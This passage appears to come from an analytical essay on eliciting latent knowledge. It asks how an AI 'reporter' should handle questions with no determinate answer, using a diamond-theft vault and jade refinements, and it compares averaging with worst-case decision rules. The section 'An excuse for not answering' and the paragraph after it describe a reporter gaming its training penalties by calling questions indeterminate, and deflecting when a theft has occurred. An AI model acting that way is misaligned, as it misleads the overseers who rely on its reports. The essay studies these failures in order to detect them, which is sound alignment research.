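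Field doubts that anyone can define "determinate" in more basic terms, but points out that we understand "not" even though nobody can define it that way either. Field instead says that to treat a question as indeterminate is to have levels of confidence in "yes" and "no" that add up to less than 1. This seems a reasonable account of the concept, but it doesn't tell anyone building a reporter which questions to treat as indeterminate.

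Mistakes in the list change the answers. If the list includes only refinements A and C, the owners get a "yes" with no warning. If it includes a Gödelizer's dictionary, they may get a warning even for a plain theft. To exclude such dictionaries, we still need constraints like those Lewis and Evans proposed, or experiments on the predictor.

Weights can also hide a disagreement. Suppose the weights are 0.90 for A, 0.04 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.02 for D. "Yes" then has an average score of 0.94 and a variance of 0.94 × 0.06 ≈ 0.056. A reporter that warns people only when the variance is above 0.1 would give no warning, although B and D still give the answer "no". Field's rule is safer because it ignores weights, so the question would have no determinate answer as long as B or D is acceptable, but it leaves more questions unanswered.

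Neither approach protects people when the list omits a distinction. Newton distinguished mass from weight, and Einstein in effect discovered that Newton's "mass" was itself indeterminate. Field thinks future physicists may find further distinctions that we miss. The post's procedure is supposed to cover every possible refinement that captures relevant information about the predictor's beliefs, but the post admits that it is hard to say what is relevant.

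### An excuse for not answering

A reporter could also learn to call a question indeterminate to avoid a penalty. Suppose training gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a penalty of *f* for calling the question indeterminate. If the reporter's best answer has probability *p* of being marked wrong, calling the question indeterminate gives a lower expected penalty whenever *p* > *f*. With *f* = 0, the reporter should do so unless it is certain of its answer. With *f* = 0.05, it should do so whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being marked wrong, whether the doubt is about the facts or the words.

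According to a comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, extrapolating safely from limited labels typically splits cases into "yes", "no" and "maybe". But a single "maybe" would combine cases like the bag of fruit, where people should look for more evidence, with cases like the heap, where they have to decide how to use a word. It would be better to have a separate answer for each kind of case and penalize the reporter for confusing them.

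The most worrying case is when the predictor has inferred that a thief took the diamond, but the video looks normal. A reporter that has learned to avoid penalties might answer, "That depends on what you mean by 'in the vault.'" To catch this, people could require the reporter to name two refinements of the question that give different answers, and the event that makes the answers differ. For the jade, it could name the change from one mineral to another, but if the diamond is in a bag across town, no refinement of "in the vault" that people would recognize gives the answer "yes".

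This check works only if people can understand the event. In 1763, the reporter would first have to teach the owners some chemistry. The post considers teaching them the ideal response, and recommends a bare warning only if that isn't possible.

The post also raises the concern that warnings will become more common as predictors improve, because better predictors will rely more on distinctions that people don't make. People could then approve plans they don't understand, which would defeat the purpose of overseeing the AI. Or they could allow only plans they understand, but then the AI might be no more useful than a team of human experts.

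### When the choice depends on what people want

Suppose a carver can use either jadeite or nephrite, but a chemist needs jadeite for an experiment. If a lump of jade turns out to be nephrite, only the carver can use it. The two can agree on all the facts about the lump and still have good reasons to refine "jade" differently.

This makes it harder to train a reporter to choose the right refinement, since labels for objective questions may not show what people want, as with the mirror-image dog. A reader of *Implications of automated ontology identification* suggested that the missing information comes from assuming there is a true boundary between "yes" and "no". But that assumption doesn't help when several boundaries are acceptable and the choice among them depends on what people want.

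Often the reporter doesn't have to choose. It could answer that the stone will still be there but will have turned into a different mineral, which is true on all four refinements. The carver and the chemist can then each decide whether that matters. This answer won't be enough if the owners don't yet know they need jadeite, since they may hear about the change and ignore it.

### Averaging or assuming the worst

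Sometimes people must decide on a plan before they have settled on a refinement. Suppose that approving the plan gains 10 if the jade counts as still being there and loses 100 if it doesn't, and that rejecting the plan gains and loses nothing. With the unequal weights above, "yes" has a total weight of 0.94. Averaging over the refinements gives

0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = 3.4,

so people should approve the plan. If they instead go by the most dangerous refinement, they should reject it, because on B and D they would lose 100.

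One problem with averaging is that it is unclear what the weights measure. If no refinement is the correct one, 0.06 can't be the probability that B or D is correct. The post suggests using the probability that people would adopt each refinement. We could at least try to predict this, but people may be unlikely to adopt a distinction because they don't know how much it matters.

Averaging can also hide the fact that the same refinement can cause many plans to fail together. Suppose people approve 100 plans like this one. If each had an independent 6% risk of theft, about six would fail, and people would gain about 94 × 10 − 6 × 100 = 340. If the risk comes from the choice of refinement, either all the plans succeed and people gain 1,000, or all of them fail and people lose 10,000. The weighted average is still 340, but the outcome of all 100 plans depends on what people should mean by "jade".

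Going by the most dangerous refinement avoids that loss without using any weights. But if refinement A or C turns out to be the one that suits people's needs, they miss out on a gain of 1,000 when all 100 plans are rejected. A far-fetched refinement could also rule out every plan. For example, under a refinement where a stone becomes a different stone whenever it loses an atom, no plan can keep the original in the vault. With averaging, a refinement like that with a weight of 0.001 would lower the value of each plan by only about 0.1.

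Sometimes neither answer is safe. Suppose doctors ask whether a patient is dead, and the acceptable definitions of death disagree. Answering "yes" could end treatment for someone who is alive on one definition, while answering "no" could delay a transplant that would save someone else. In such cases, it makes more sense to compare the worst results of each action than to look for the safest answer.

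Going by the worst case seems better when a loss would be permanent and people have already excluded far-fetched refinements. Averaging seems reasonable when losses are small and reversible. Before using either rule, people should look for another plan that avoids the disagreement. For example, if the owners can protect the vault with a better lock instead of changing the stone's chemistry, the jade will still be in the vault under all four refinements.
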